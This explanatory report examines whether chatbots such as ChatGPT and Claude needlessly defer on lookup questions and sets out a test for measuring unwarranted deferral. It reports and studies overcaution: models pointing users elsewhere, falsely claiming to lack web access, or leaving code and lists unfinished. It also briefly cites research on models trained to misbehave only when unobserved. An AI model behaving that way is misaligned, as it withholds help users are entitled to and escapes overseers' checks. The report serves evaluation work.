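# Do language models avoid answering lookup questions? The evidence, the causes, and how to measure and correct it

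## What the complaint says and what "built-in" would mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are neural networks that have learned patterns from a very large body of text and produce replies word by word. Many people use these chatbots to look up a date, a figure or a ranking, as they once used an encyclopaedia or a search engine. Some report that the chatbot tells them where to find the answer, or asks whether they would like it to search, without giving the answer itself. In late 2023, for instance, Semafor described a user who asked GPT-4 for a list of calendar dates and at first got a suggestion to try a different tool.

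When a chatbot avoids answering a lookup question, users often call it lazy. The word describes what they see and implies no motive in the software. Some also suspect that the behaviour is built in, which is harder to define because a chatbot's reply depends on a trained network, instructions that a company places before the user's message, and settings that govern web search. Changing one of these may not change the others.

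### One question, seven replies

A lookup question is one whose answer is a fact, list or ranking that a reference source already states. An example is "What are the ten largest ports in the world by container traffic?" Diario del Puerto's *World Container Ports Top 50* (2026) gives the full answer for 2025, in millions of TEU (twenty-foot equivalent units, the usual measure of container volume): Shanghai 55.06, Singapore 44.66, Ningbo-Zhoushan 43.87, Shenzhen 35.41, Qingdao 32.89, Guangzhou 27.68, Busan 24.88, Tianjin 24.03, Jebel Ali in Dubai 15.55 and Port Klang in Malaysia 15.13.

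A chatbot might reply in any of these ways:

| Reply | What the user reads | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | All ten ports in order, with the year | Answer |
| Answer with a hedge | All ten ports, and a note that the ranking may have changed since | Answer |
| Partial list | Shanghai, Singapore and Ningbo-Zhoushan, then "several other Asian ports" | Incomplete answer |
| Offer to search | A question: should the chatbot look up the latest ranking? | Deferral |
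| Pointer to a website | The name of a trade journal that prints a yearly ranking | Deferral |
| Claim of having no web access | A statement that the chatbot cannot browse and so cannot give current rankings | Abstention; also a deferral if it sends the user to a source |
| Confident wrong answer | Ten ports with Hong Kong in third place and no caveat | Wrong answer |

An abstention is any reply that gives no answer, including "I don't know." A deferral is an abstention that sends the user to a source or tool, or offers to search. An offer to search counts because the user has already asked and now has to ask again. A hedge is a caveat attached to an answer. When a chatbot says it has no web access, the claim is a hedge if the ten ports follow it and an abstention if nothing does. This classification doesn't depend on whether the claim is true, and some chatbots that make it do have a search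 tool.

Researchers define abstention more broadly than this report does, which matters when comparing published figures. The survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query but treats it as a spectrum, and one of its five types of abstaining expression is a cautious answer with a disclaimer. It counts a reply such as "I can't answer, but I suppose it might be Shanghai" as partial abstention, but under the definitions above that reply is a hedged answer. The automated grader in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models hold back on unanswerable questions, is instructed to look for "I don't know", "I am not sure", other expressions of high uncertainty, and objections to the question itself. Neither definition has a separate category for replies that refer the user to a website, which are mostly what the complaint is about.

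A partial list is a different fault from a deferral. A chatbot that names three ports out of ten has tried to answer the question but stopped early. The likely causes also differ. For example, Anthropic, the company behind Claude, instructs one of its models to give "focused and concise" responses, which could shorten a list without making the model more likely to send people elsewhere. Counting partial lists as deferrals confuses a problem of length with a problem of willingness to answer. Some responses are mixed, such as three ports followed by a link for the rest, and for those it is safest to record the missing items and the pointer separately.

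The confident wrong answer does the most damage of the seven because it looks like the full answer. Diario del Puerto puts Hong Kong fourteenth for 2025, but a reader who does not know that has no way to notice a wrong ranking. A deferral wastes a minute of the user's time and causes some irritation. A company that wants fewer wrong answers may therefore accept more deferrals, and anyone trying to remove deferrals has to check what replaces them.

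### How a reply comes about

A model's training starts with pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers expose a network to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, which produces a "base model". OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the task with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The network predicts the next word, and the training procedure slightly adjusts its weights, the many numbers that make up the model, to make better predictions more likely. OpenAI states that the weights do not contain copies of the training texts.

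When a model puts Shanghai first, it does so because training on many texts that put Shanghai first shifted its weights in that direction, not because it reads the name off a stored table. Answering from training alone, with no search, is called closed-book answering. It is limited by the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing.

A base model continues text. Developers turn it into something that answers questions through further training, called post-training. This includes supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from a specific dataset, and reinforcement learning, where developers reward some outputs and penalise others. One form of reinforcement learning, preference training, rewards replies that human or automated raters score higher. Preference training could produce a habit of deferral without anyone planning it. Suppose raters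 cannot easily check a list of ten ports and tend to score a courteous pointer to a trade journal above a list that might be wrong. Training would then make courteous pointers more common, possibly on many topics besides ports.

The result is a model, which the *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes from the system people use. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Two of the parts a company adds when it builds the system matter for deferral.

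One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company or developer places before the user's message. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the Claude apps use one at the start of every conversation to supply up-to-date information and encourage certain behaviours. The model receives these instructions as text along with the user's question, and both affect its answer.

The other is the search tool. According to Anthropic's developer page *Web search tool*, "Claude decides when to search based on the prompt". The company's software then runs the search and returns the results, several times if necessary, and the model writes a final reply with its sources. The "decision" is itself model output. Given the question about ports, the model produces either a search request or the beginning of a reply. It can make two errors, under-search (failing to search when the answer needs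 it) and over-search (searching when it does not help). An offer to search falls somewhere between, since the model has the tool but asks permission to use it.

Two further facts make it harder to draw conclusions from a single reply. OpenAI notes that generation is partly random, so the same question may get a list one time and a link the next, even if the system hasn't changed. Developers also keep changing their products after release, by fine-tuning them further and connecting them to databases of recent facts, so two people who used "ChatGPT" a few months apart may be describing different systems.

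### Three things "built-in" could mean

Somebody who says that deferral is built in might mean that the trained model has a disposition to defer. The tendency would then be in the weights and so be present in every product that uses the model. One can test for it by asking the model the question through the API (the interface developers use to access a model from their own software), with no system prompt and no mention of a search tool. If the model still sends people to a trade journal, over many repetitions and several wordings, yet produces the correct ten ports when told to answer from memory, the disposition reading has good support. Comparing the base model with the finished one would help show whether pretraining or post-training is responsible. That comparison is difficult in practice because a base model is not built to hold a conversation, and companies often keep theirs private.

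They might instead mean that the company has told the model to defer. For example, in the 9 November 2026 entry of *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), Anthropic instructs the model to respond to questions about message limits, pricing and in-app features by saying it doesn't know and pointing to the support website.

If an instruction in the prompt causes the deferral, removing the instruction should stop it. The model should defer in the app but not through the API, or stop deferring when a tester deletes one sentence from the prompt. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, made a small comparison like this with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's prompt for the apps contained details about the model, and when he asked through the API what model he was talking to, he got a much less specific answer. His question was about the model's identity, so the result isn't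 evidence about rankings, but the same method can be used to test them.

A published prompt may be only part of what a model receives, so finding no such instruction about rankings there doesn't rule one out. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its current models, and only some chats with web search turned off use it. The company does not publish the versions for chats with search turned on, where an offer to search is most likely to appear. Willison adds that the published text leaves out the tool descriptions, which explain what each tool does.

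"Built-in" could also refer to a product decision about when to search. A company can leave search off by default, give the user a switch, or require an administrator to enable it for a whole organisation. With search off, a model asked for the latest ranking may well tell the user where to look instead of answering, regardless of what its weights and written instructions would otherwise produce. This can be tested by asking the same model the same question with search on. If it then searches and gives the full list, the product decision explains the deferral. Where the product shows a record of tool calls, that record can also show whether a chatbot that claimed to have no web access had a search tool available at the time.

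In the Opus 4.7 prompt, Anthropic warns the model that its visible list of tools is incomplete and tells it to check for a suitable tool before reporting that a capability is unavailable. This rule suggests that models sometimes say they lack tools they could have found, though a company may also write such a rule as a precaution.

These readings can all be true of the same reply. A system prompt works only because training has made the network follow instructions, and a weak disposition to defer may appear only when the prompt includes a sentence about outdated knowledge. It can also be hard to separate the network from the product. When a company turns search on but lets the model choose whether to use it, as Anthropic describes for developers, a failure to search may come from the weights even though it looks like a fault in the product. In practice, it is enough to know which change stops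 the deferral. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon and a user can change a setting in seconds, but changing a disposition in the weights usually takes more training.

### When sending the user elsewhere is right

The ranking of ports has changed since 2025. On 26 August 2026, the Maritime Executive's *Ningbo-Zhoushan Tops Singapore as World's Second Busiest Container Port* (2026) reported that Ningbo-Zhoushan had passed Singapore by 158,310 TEU in the first half of the year and that Tianjin had overtaken Busan. It also reported that Jebel Ali had dropped to 32nd after war closed the Strait of Hormuz, as did PortCalls' *Shanghai port still busiest in H1 2026* (2026). Both outlets used figures from the shipping analysts Alphaliner, who count Los Angeles and Long Beach as one port and rank the pair ninth. Diario del Puerto counts them separately and ranks them 18th and 21st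 for 2025. Its figures for the two add up to 20.11 million TEU, which would have made the pair ninth in that year too and pushed Port Klang out of the top ten. The correct answer therefore depends on the period and on how ports are counted, and a user who asks for "the ten largest ports" has specified neither.

Claude Opus 4.7 has a reliable knowledge cutoff at the end of January 2026, according to its prompt. Without search it cannot have learned the ranking for the first half of that year, so if a user asks for exactly that ranking, the right reply is to point to a source. If the user asks the looser question, an older list with its year attached gives them most of what they wanted. Diario del Puerto's list for 2025 shares nine of its ten names with Alphaliner's for early 2026, and Diario del Puerto's figures for 2024 give the same ten ports in the same order as those for 2025. Anthropic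 asks for something similar on current news and events. The model should give its most recent information from before the cutoff, note that it may be outdated, and point to web search. That is a hedged answer, and it becomes a deferral only if the model leaves out the information and just points to search.

A model without a search tool can also be justified in deferring on older facts. For example, a yearbook may list a minor port's container volume for 1994, but the model may not have learned the figure well enough to reproduce it. In that case, saying it doesn't know and naming the yearbook helps the user more than guessing.

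Some errors are dangerous enough to justify deferral even where the model would probably be right. The Opus 4.7 prompt covers one such case, the dose of an over-the-counter medicine for a child, which is a lookup question in the strict sense because the label states the answer. Under the prompt, a model with search should find the label and check it against an official copy. If it has no search or can't find the label, it should give no number from memory and should refer the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Anthropic's reason is that a small error can cause real harm to an infant or toddler.

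The remaining complaint is about unwarranted deferrals, in which the model defers on a question it could have answered correctly from memory or with the tools it had. Questions like the child's dose should be counted separately, because a correct memory is not reason enough to answer them. For the other questions, a deferral alone doesn't show whether the model could have answered. That takes a second observation, in which the same model with the same tools answers correctly after the user insists or on another attempt. Computing a deferral rate, the share of answerable questions that end in a deferral, makes sense only with such evidence. If the model names the wrong ports when pressed, referring the user to the trade journal was probably the better reply.

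## What users reported, and what their reports can show

The best-documented complaints that a chatbot would not do its work concern GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. The complaints increased that November, OpenAI responded publicly, and outsiders tested some of the proposed explanations. Most of the complaints were about code and files, so they are limited evidence about lookup questions.

### The GPT-4 episode

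According to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, users were already complaining about GPT-4 in the summer of 2023, when OpenAI replaced the March version with a June one. The model's behaviour had changed on some tasks. Nagpaul (2024), in *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*, cites a Stanford and Berkeley study in which accuracy on problems such as identifying prime numbers fell from about 97% to under 3% in three months. But Semafor wrote that small adjustments to the models had also led some users that year to conclude wrongly that ChatGPT was losing its capabilities.

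A new wave of complaints followed the November release of GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper, newer version of the model. The user who wanted a list of dates was Matthew Wensing, a startup founder, and The Daily Dot's *Dawg it won't listen* details his exchange with GPT-4. Wensing asked it to list every week until 5 May 2024. GPT-4 replied that it couldn't "generate an exhaustive list of each individual week", gave a rough estimate of 24 weeks, and recommended a date calculator or a programming tool for a more accurate count. The estimate was one week too high, since Monday 27 November to Sunday 5 May is exactly 23 weeks. When Wensing showed GPT-4 how the list should look, it produced one.

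Will DePue, then at OpenAI, asked on X for more examples. Semafor reported that two OpenAI employees had publicly blamed a known software bug for at least some of the problems, but the company did not answer Semafor's request for comment. Many users suspected that OpenAI was saving money. Semafor acknowledged that shorter answers cost less to produce, and OpenAI had just paused new subscriptions because demand exceeded its capacity. However, Semafor found no evidence of a deliberate policy.

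On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) used ChatGPT's account on X to reply to feedback about GPT-4 "getting lazier". It wrote, "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional", and added that model behaviour can be unpredictable and that it was looking into a fix. In a second post, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, OpenAI said that an update may degrade only a subset of prompts, and that customers and employees may take a long time to notice. It did not think the model had "somehow changed itself" since 11 November. In further posts, OpenAI described training as an "artisanal multi-person effort" and, according to CIO Dive, wrote that separate training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in refusal behaviour, among other things.

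These statements are consistent with a real fault that arrived with the 11 November update and took users two weeks to notice, but also with no fault at all. They cover only the model, not ChatGPT's system prompt or tools. Some of the press read more into them. TechRadar's *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT has been getting ‘lazier’* attributed the decline to the lack of updates, although OpenAI had not claimed this. Griffin (2023), in *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy*, was more careful and noted that OpenAI gave no indication of whether the complaints had convinced it. Android Authority's *We've come full circle with AI* (2023) likewise described the post as acknowledging feedback, not a fault.

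OpenAI's next statement, *New embedding models and API updates* (25 January 2024), announced an updated GPT-4 Turbo preview for developers that "completes tasks like code generation more thoroughly". OpenAI hoped the update would reduce "laziness", by which it meant leaving a task unfinished. The announcement gives no cause or measurement and doesn't mention factual questions.

The Aider project, which makes an open-source tool for editing code with language models, did test the January model. Its *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes the test, a set of 89 Python tasks designed to provoke comments such as "…include original method body…" in place of code. The November model left such comments on 12 of the tasks when using Aider's standard editing format. The January model scored better than the November model in that format but worse in a newer one, and Aider's *The January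 GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* concluded that overall it "seems lazier". Three months later, Aider (2024) found the next GPT-4 Turbo "much more prone" to the fault than either earlier model. These results can't settle how the January update behaved for most users, because the test was built to provoke one coding fault, but they do show that OpenAI's stated intention is weak evidence of a fix.

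On 4 February 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that the model "should now be much less lazy", as Nagpaul reported the next day. He mentioned a software update but gave no figures. OpenAI did not explain in any of these statements what had gone wrong.

### How many of the cases were lookup questions

Semafor, The Daily Dot, Nagpaul and a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *ChatGPT is getting lazy and constantly refusing to help*, together describe thirteen kinds of request in enough detail to classify them, including both what the user wanted and the response they received.

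| Kind of request | What users described | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup question | The list of weeks; a question about JavaScript | 2 |
| Long list or table | A table that stopped after three lines | 1 |
| Code | An expansion of about 50 lines; a full program that came with gaps; a Pong game with placeholders | 3 |
| Files, links and browsing | A file conversion; a web link; a Python file; the user's own code repository; a false claim of having no web access | 5 |
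| Other writing | A short summary that came out as an essay; a text for which the user got advice on how to begin | 2 |

Only two of the thirteen are lookup questions, and neither is a plain request for a figure or a ranking. Wensing's request qualifies because the weeks can be looked up in any calendar, but it could equally be classed as a request for a long list. It is the better documented of the two. The chatbot produced the list once it was given an example, which indicates that its earlier deferral was unwarranted.

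In the JavaScript case, ChatGPT recommended MDN Web Docs and JavaScript.info, two reference sites for programmers, "for comprehensive insights". The user did not post the question, and the quoted sentence may have come at the end of a longer reply that answered it. The same user wrote that ChatGPT had answered such questions before. If so, this too was an unwarranted deferral, but readers of the thread can't check. After some pressure from the user, ChatGPT also said that it could browse the web. Its failure to use search is a separate problem.

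A controlled test supports complaints that chatbots avoid long outputs. *LIFEBench* (2025), which asks models for texts of a set length, describes two ways in which models fall short before reaching the limit of their abilities. In one, the model declines outright, citing the length or a platform rule, and suggests an alternative. In the other, it calls the task impractical and supplies an outline or a summary. Both resemble what users saw in November 2023. However, a ranking of ten ports takes only ten lines, so a reluctance to write at length wouldn't explain why a chatbot doesn't provide one.

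### The winter-break test

Someone replying to OpenAI's December post suggested that a model that imitates people might be less useful in winter if it knows the date. Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal-data company UniCourt, tested the idea within days, and Willison (2023) reproduced his description on 11 December. Lynch gave GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task over the API, setting the date to May in one system prompt and December in another, and collected 477 replies with each. The mean length was 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of about 5%.

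Lynch compared the means with a t-test and got p < 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If the date makes no difference and the test's assumptions hold, random variation alone would produce a gap this large less than once in four million tries.

Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, disputed this. *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* (van der Watt, 2023) reports his objection that the t-test was invalid because reply lengths are not normally distributed. He ran a test suited to such data and found no significant difference. His numbers are available only second-hand. Ximalaya Technology Team's *Why Is ChatGPT Getting Lazier?* describes a replication, probably Arawjo's, with 80 replies for each month and p ≈ 0.089, but it says this figure also came from a t-test.

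The objection that reply lengths are not normally distributed is weaker than it sounds. A t-test compares averages, and averages of 477 replies are close to normally distributed unless a few extreme replies dominate them.

The replication was too small to refute Lynch. His p-value corresponds to a gap of about 5.2 standard errors, so one standard error was roughly 212 / 5.2 ≈ 41 characters. For two groups of n replies with standard deviation s, the standard error is s√(2/n), which puts s at about 630 characters. The replication had 80 replies in each group, so with the same spread its standard error would be about 100 characters. A real gap of 212 characters would then be only 2.1 standard errors, and the result would be significant (p below 0.05) slightly more than half the time. The replication's p-value of 0.089 is about what one could expect whether or not Lynch was right.

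A larger problem is that Lynch compared two months, which could differ for reasons unrelated to winter. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only the date in the system prompts of six openly available models, using settings that always produced the same reply for the same date. Moving from one date in 2024–2026 to another changed the length of an answer by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. Some answers got longer and others shorter, so the changes would partly cancel in an average like Lynch's, but they show that an arbitrary change of date is enough to alter how much a model writes.

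*Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) measured the accuracy of nine models across the dates of 2024. Scores varied with the date, but the median correlation between date and accuracy was 0.02. This doesn't rule out a winter dip, because low scores in both January and December would leave no trend across the year. Comparing the models with each other is more informative. If models had learned from people to make less effort in winter, they should tend to do badly on the same dates, but a given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, which is what chance would produce.

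Neither paper tested the 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, so Lynch's gap may have been real. The seasonal explanation has little support, and a proper test would have needed all twelve months and more than one task. Even a real gap would not have shown that the model avoided work, because a program of 4,086 characters can be as complete as one of 4,298.

### Later complaints, and some known causes

It is hard to find well-documented reports from 2025 and 2026 of chatbots telling people to look elsewhere for answers to lookup questions. The well-documented complaints from those years are mostly about effort, meaning how long a model reasons before it answers, and developers have named causes for these.

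Around the end of 2025, users in the OpenAI forum thread *Model selection not being honored* complained that GPT-5.2 skipped its reasoning and gave noticeably worse answers. On 4 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that on 10 January it had lowered the Standard and Light thinking times in ChatGPT because users preferred faster responses. The same change had lowered the Extended setting by mistake, and OpenAI then restored it. Some of the complaints predate the January change, so it cannot explain all of them.

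Anthropic published a fuller account after weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the spring of 2026:

- On 4 March Anthropic cut the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March a change meant to clear old reasoning once, after an hour's idleness, began to clear it at every turn. Claude then seemed forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
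- On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words "unless the task requires more detail". A later test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The first change was a deliberate reduction of effort, which is what GPT-4 users had suspected in 2023. All three changes were to the product and did not affect developers who used the models through the API. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems" but that the models were not the cause. Anthropic's account does not mention deferral. It is useful for lookup questions mainly as a precedent, because it shows that a company can reduce a model's effort without retraining it and that users may notice before the company understands what has happened.

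Users can also miss a change. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5 the same questions every day and also asked for its knowledge cutoff. The model usually gave January 2026, but on six days in September it gave the end of August. Its comments on those days averaged 82.5 characters instead of 71.0, and their length returned to normal on the one day in between when the model again gave January. This suggests that a different version was answering for part of the month. A chat user could have found this out only by asking the model about itself.

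### What a collection of complaints leaves open

DePue's request for examples in November 2023 was a sensible way to look for a bug, but people whose lists came out complete had nothing to send him. The thirteen requests in the table have the same selection bias. They show which complaints people found worth posting, so two in thirteen is not an estimate of how often lookup questions fail.

Screenshots can't show how often a chatbot needlessly defers, because they don't show how many questions went well. If a chatbot receives ten million lookup questions a day and needlessly defers on one in a thousand, it gives 10,000 bad replies a day, enough for a steady supply of screenshots. A chatbot that defers on one question in ten but has fewer users, or users who seldom post, could generate the same number. Researchers avoid this problem by deciding in advance what to ask and when. *Daily and Weekly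 Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026), for example, put one physics problem to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025 and scored all 6,930 replies.

Random variation between replies can also look like a decline. If a model consistently defers on a certain question 10% of the time, then of the people who ask it once in October and once in November, 9% will get an answer first and a deferral second (0.9 × 0.1), and another 9% will get the reverse. The first group has reason to post that the chatbot has become lazy, but hardly anyone in the second group will post that it has improved. Random variation can also make the remedies that users recommend to each other, such as telling ChatGPT that they have no fingers, seem to work, because nine in ten people would get an answer on the second try without them. A second try can show that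 the model was able to answer, as it did for Wensing, but it can't show why the reply changed.

Users' expectations also change. Someone replying to OpenAI's December post asked whether users now expected more or were trying a wider range of tasks. The Daily Dot found a Reddit user who argued that the new GPT-4 followed instructions more closely and so needed more precise instructions, and another who had written detailed instructions and still saw the model ignore them. In June 2023, months before the episode, someone on the same forum had asked, "Is GPT-4 becoming lazy? Or is it me?" Neither the user nor anyone reading the post can tell whether the model or the user changed without saved replies to the same question from before and after the suspected change.

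Complaints can still be useful, as the Claude Code case shows. Anthropic found the early reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and its own tests did not at first reproduce the problems. It credits the fixes to users who sent feedback from within the tool or posted "specific, reproducible examples". Many of the posts from late 2023, by contrast, included neither the exact prompt nor the full reply, so others could not reproduce what they described.

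## How to test a model for avoiding lookup questions

Testing how often a model defers requires a few hundred questions with known answers, API access to the model, and two people to read the replies. The main result is the unwarranted deferral rate. Repeating the test without the system prompt or with a different search setting shows whether the rate depends on either.

### Choosing the questions

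The questions should vary in the type of answer, the age of the fact and how obscure it is, since each could affect deferral. The set should include single facts (the year a treaty took effect), rankings (the ten largest ports) and long lists (every member of an organisation with its year of joining). Long lists should be a separate group because *LIFEBench* found that models sometimes avoid a task only because the answer is long.

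Some answers have not changed for decades, some changed a few years ago, and some changed after the model's knowledge cutoff. To find the newest group, *AbstentionBench* compared two versions of FreshQA, a regularly updated question set, from before and after the models' cutoffs, and counted a question as unanswerable if its answer had changed between them. A tester can do the same with two editions of a yearbook. A model without search is usually right to defer on these questions, but they belong in the test because they show whether it defers more on new facts than on old ones.

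Obscurity is harder to measure because companies seldom publish their training data, so outsiders can't count how often a fact appears in it. The number of people who view the subject's encyclopaedia article is a rough substitute. Testing only famous facts would probably make deferral look rare, and testing only obscure ones would make most deferrals look justified.

Three question types, three ages and two levels of obscurity make 18 groups, so 22 questions per group gives 396 in total. That is enough to estimate the overall rate but not to draw firm conclusions about a single group. Even if the model defers on none of the 22 questions in a group, its true rate there could be as high as 15%.

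The tester should write a reference answer for every question before the first run, including the period and the counting rule. For the question about ports, that means stating the year and whether Los Angeles and Long Beach count as one. Users rarely specify either, so the test should also include looser wordings of some questions, with more than one acceptable answer. Questions like the one about the child's dose go in a separate set.

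### Finding out what the model can answer

The tester has to make the model attempt every question to find out which ones it can answer. The tester puts each question in a new conversation with an instruction such as "Answer from memory. Give your best answer even if you are unsure, and do not refer me to a source," and then compares the reply with the reference answer.

One attempt is not enough to show whether a model can answer a question, because its replies vary. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) represents a model's ability to answer a question by its expected accuracy, the average correctness over all the replies it might give. You can estimate this by asking the question repeatedly. In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sampled several replies to each question and treated the question as known if the share of correct replies reached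 a threshold.

If the threshold is four correct replies out of five, a question that the model gets right half the time will pass 19% of the time. Requiring eight out of ten cuts this to about 5%, while a question that the model gets right nine times in ten still passes 93% of the time. A strict threshold suits this test because the complaint is about facts the model can reliably give. Also reporting the result for a looser threshold, such as five out of ten, shows whether the conclusion depends on the choice of threshold.

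The questions should be open ones, such as asking for a year or a list of ten ports, so that lucky guesses are rare enough to ignore. A model can often guess the answer to a true-or-false question. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three commercial models logic problems to mark as true or false, and then repeated them with "Unknown" as an extra option. The models chose "Unknown" on 34.5% of the problems, although every problem had a definite answer. When the researchers reran those problems without that option, the models got about 66% of them right. A model that knows a share α of the answers and guesses the rest will get α + (1 − α)/2 of them right, so 66% implies that the models knew only about 32% of the answers they had withheld.

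The wording of the forcing instruction matters too. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a message from an insistent user asking the model to confirm a claim raised abstention by 41.3 percentage points in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, when the evidence supplied with the question was neutral. According to the paper, a model unable to confirm the claim may have replied that it could not answer. A tester should therefore ask for the answer, never for confirmation, and try at least two wordings on a sample. If the instruction fails to make the model answer, the questions on which it defers most persistently will drop out of the answerable set, and the measured unwarranted deferral rate will be too low.

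For the runs with search, the tester needs a second set of forced answers, collected with search on and an instruction to use it. With search, the model will be able to answer many questions that it can't answer from memory, so each search setting has its own set of answerable questions.

### Running the same questions under different conditions

The four main conditions combine the system prompt and the search tool.

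| | Search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | The trained model answering closed-book | The trained model with a tool it may use |
| Company's system prompt | The same model under the company's instructions | The condition closest to the app |

Everything else has to stay the same, including the model version, the wording of the questions and the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. Many system prompts state the date, so deleting the prompt also deletes the date, and Zahran and colleagues found that changing only the date can alter the length of replies. The simplest solution is to keep a line with the date in every condition.

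The tester should ask the model each question several times per condition, in a new conversation each time. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), a benchmark of questions about Arctic science, used three separate calls per condition, which produced 9,312 replies across 194 questions, eight models and two conditions. A lookup test with 400 questions, four conditions and three calls needs 4,800 replies from one model, plus 4,000 for the closed-book forced answers if each question gets ten attempts. A tester who suspects the company's instructions of causing the avoidance can start with the two conditions without search, which reduces the 4,800 replies to 2,400.

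Any money for more calls is better spent on new questions than on further repeats. When Ling and colleagues reran the problems that models had answered with "Unknown", the models chose it again on all three attempts for 66.1% of them. If every problem had been equally likely to get that answer, the figure would have been 8.2%. If deferral is similarly concentrated on particular questions, a tenth reply to the same question will add little.

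The conditions should also run at the same time, because a company may replace the model partway through the test, as probably happened with Claude Sonnet 5 in September 2026. If the test included the system prompt one week and left it out the next, a difference in the results could come from either the prompt or the new model.

Even the test condition closest to the app, the API with the published prompt, only approximates it, because companies may not publish every instruction the app uses. A useful check is to type about fifty of the test questions into the app by hand, with memory and personal instructions switched off. If the app defers much more often than the API does with the published prompt, something unpublished is probably the cause.

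A low rate in all these conditions doesn't rule out deferral in others. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes small models trained to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. In that condition, one of them completed only part of a list. The researchers tried ten techniques for drawing out the hidden behaviour, with 100 replies per technique from each model, and could not distinguish these models from harmless controls. They trained the models to behave this way deliberately, so ordinary deferral is probably easier to find. But if a complaint arose in a particular context, such as a long conversation or a chat with an uploaded file, the tester should add that context as a condition.

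### Grading the replies

The grader, whether a person or another model, should record whether the reply contains all, part or none of the requested answer, whether what it contains matches the reference answer, and whether it sends the user to a source or offers to search. These records are enough to place the reply in one of the classes already defined. A full, correct answer followed by a link still counts as an answer, and an answer that contradicts the reference counts as wrong even if a link follows it.

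Asking the grader only whether the model "abstained" would mix hedged answers with deferrals. Yang and colleagues detected abstentions by looking for phrases such as "I'm not able to", but some of the replies they caught also contained the correct answer, and they counted these as correct when calculating accuracy. An existing automated grader may also need changes. The one in *AbstentionBench* counts some caveated answers as abstentions and is given a label for whether abstention was appropriate. For a lookup test, the grader should be given the question, the reference answer and the reply, but not the condition.

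The comparison below uses one result per question, so the tester has to combine the three replies to each. A simple rule is to count the model as deferring on a question if it defers in at least two of the three replies. This hides occasional deferrals, so the tester should also report the share of all replies in which the model defers, which is closer to what a user asking once would experience.

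### The deferral rate in a worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester asks a model 400 questions with the company's system prompt in place and search turned off. By forcing the model to answer every question, the tester finds that it can answer 300 correctly.

| Questions | Number | Deferrals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can answer | 300 | 36 | 12% |
| The model cannot answer | 100 | 30 | 30% |
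| All | 400 | 66 | 16.5% |

The raw deferral rate is 66/400, or 16.5%. It includes 30 deferrals on questions that the model would have got wrong. The unwarranted deferral rate leaves these out:

unwarranted deferral rate = deferrals on answerable questions ÷ all answerable questions = 36/300 = 12%

The raw rate also depends on how hard the questions are. If the tester added another 100 questions that the model can't answer, and it deferred on 30 of those too, the raw rate would rise to 19.2% while the unwarranted rate stayed at 12%. The share of deferrals that are unwarranted (36/66, or 55%) is easy to confuse with these rates, but it doesn't measure how often the model defers on questions it can answer.

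Yang and colleagues devised an earlier measure of this kind, the over-conservativeness score. It is the share of questions that a model answered correctly before being trained to admit ignorance but declined to answer afterwards. The unwarranted deferral rate counts only deferrals, not every form of "I don't know", and it compares one model's normal replies with its forced ones instead of comparing two versions of a model.

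A different 300 questions would have given a somewhat different rate. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for a proportion, runs from

(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root term. Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 36 out of 300 the interval is about 8.8% to 16.2%. With only 100 answerable questions and the same rate it would be 7.0% to 19.8%, too wide to tell an occasional nuisance from a fault on one question in five. The interval covers only the choice of questions. Errors in grading or in deciding what the model can answer come on top.

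The tester should also count the wrong answers among the 70 unanswerable questions on which the model did not defer, since a wrong answer does more harm than a deferral. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* measures both false abstention and "false commitment", which is choosing an answer when none of the options is valid. It uses pairs of multiple-choice questions that are identical except that one lacks the correct option. In a lookup test, the tester should report the rate of wrong answers next to the deferral rate for every condition.

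### Comparing the model with and without its instructions

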